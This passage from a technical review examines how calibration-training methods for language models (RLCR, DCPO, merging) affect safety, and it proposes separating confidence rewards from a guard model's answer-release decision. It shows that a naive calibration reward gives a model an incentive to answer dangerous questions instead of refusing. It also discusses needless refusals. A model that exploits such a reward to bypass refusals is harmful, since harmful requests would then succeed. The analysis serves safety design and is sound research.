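The benefit over RLCR is mainly in accuracy. Part of the gain over the second row comes from how confidence was measured, since the model trained only on right answers reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence figure.

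This result doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which shows that a perfectly trained model would be both accurate and honest. Ma and colleagues study what happens before training reaches that point. Their argument about interference has a gap because it assumes fixed accuracy when deriving how confidence should change, but a model that becomes more accurate is less overconfident at the same level of confidence. Better support comes from their experiment. When they recombined the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.26.

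DCPO's reward for confidence uses the absolute distance from the target, which doesn't always favour honesty. If the target were only whether one answer was right, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an average error of 0.48 by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%. DCPO reduces this problem by including the average over eight answers in the target, and squaring the distance would remove it.

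### What the researchers measured

| Method | Effect on calibration | Safety result in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11 | None, but replies don't change if it rescales only the reported confidence |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 | None, only comparisons of general quality |
| Merging at equal weights (Gemma-3-12B) | ECE from 0.53 to 0.27 | ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 43.3 |
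| Distributional control | Not measured | None, only compliance with rules about content |
| Other divergence penalties | A stronger penalty limits the rise in error | None, only how well the model ranks replies by preference |
| Diverse preference learning | Better calibrated than the starting model on two tests | None |
| RLCR | ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03, but 0.21 on other tests | None |
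| DCPO | ECE of stated confidence 0.13, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training | None |

Merging is the only method whose effect on safety has been tested directly, and it made the model less safe. That was likely, because merging brings back weights from a model without safety training. The result doesn't show whether the other methods weaken safety as much.

### Separating confidence from permission to speak

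A calibration reward could weaken refusals if a developer simply added it to safety training. Suppose a refusal counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so it earns nothing under RLCR. An answer with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, where p is the probability that it is correct, so the model gains by answering every dangerous question.

Rewarding refusals doesn't easily solve this. If a refusal earns 0.5 points, the model should answer only when p², the square of its confidence, is above 0.5, which means it is more than 71% sure. It would then still answer the dangerous questions it knows most about. A reward above 1 would make it refuse every dangerous question, but also any harmless question mislabelled as dangerous in the training data.

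The problem is that one score has to settle both how sure the model is and whether it may speak. A better design would separate them:

1. The model drafts an answer and a confidence that the user can't see. The developer trains the confidence with a reward such as RLCR's, regardless of whether the answer is allowed.
2. A separate guard model decides whether the user may see the answer. Its verdict has no effect on the rewards for the answer or the confidence.
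3. If the guard model allows the answer, the system shows it with its original confidence. Otherwise, the system says that a rule prevents it from answering, and doesn't draw again.
4. The developer privately marks the withheld answers as well as the released ones.

The last step is needed because a filter that removes right answers can make a calibrated model look overconfident. In the earlier example about hazardous chemicals, the private record would still show 80% accuracy, so the developer would know the model was calibrated. But only 67% of the answers users see would be right. The system should therefore show users 67% confidence on this topic and keep 80% in its private record.

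This design has weaknesses. The private drafts may contain dangerous information, so the operator has to secure them. Stating the confidence of a withheld answer would let an attacker judge whether it is worth extracting. Training the model on dangerous questions could also teach it dangerous facts. A developer could train the confidence only on harmless questions, but RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests suggests that the benefit might only partly carry over to dangerous ones. Separate rewards still change the same weights, so later safety training of the main model could shift its confidence.

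DCPO comes closest to this design, but its experiments covered mathematics and code and didn't restrict which answers the model could give. The RLCR experiments and Tan and colleagues' comparison of rewards didn't impose a safety rule either. A direct test would start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and train its confidence with one of these rewards. It would then measure the model's ECE on matched harmless and sensitive questions, its rate of needless refusals, and how often harmful requests succeed. If the ECE fell on both kinds of question and the other two rates didn't rise, the developer would have restored calibration without reducing safety.
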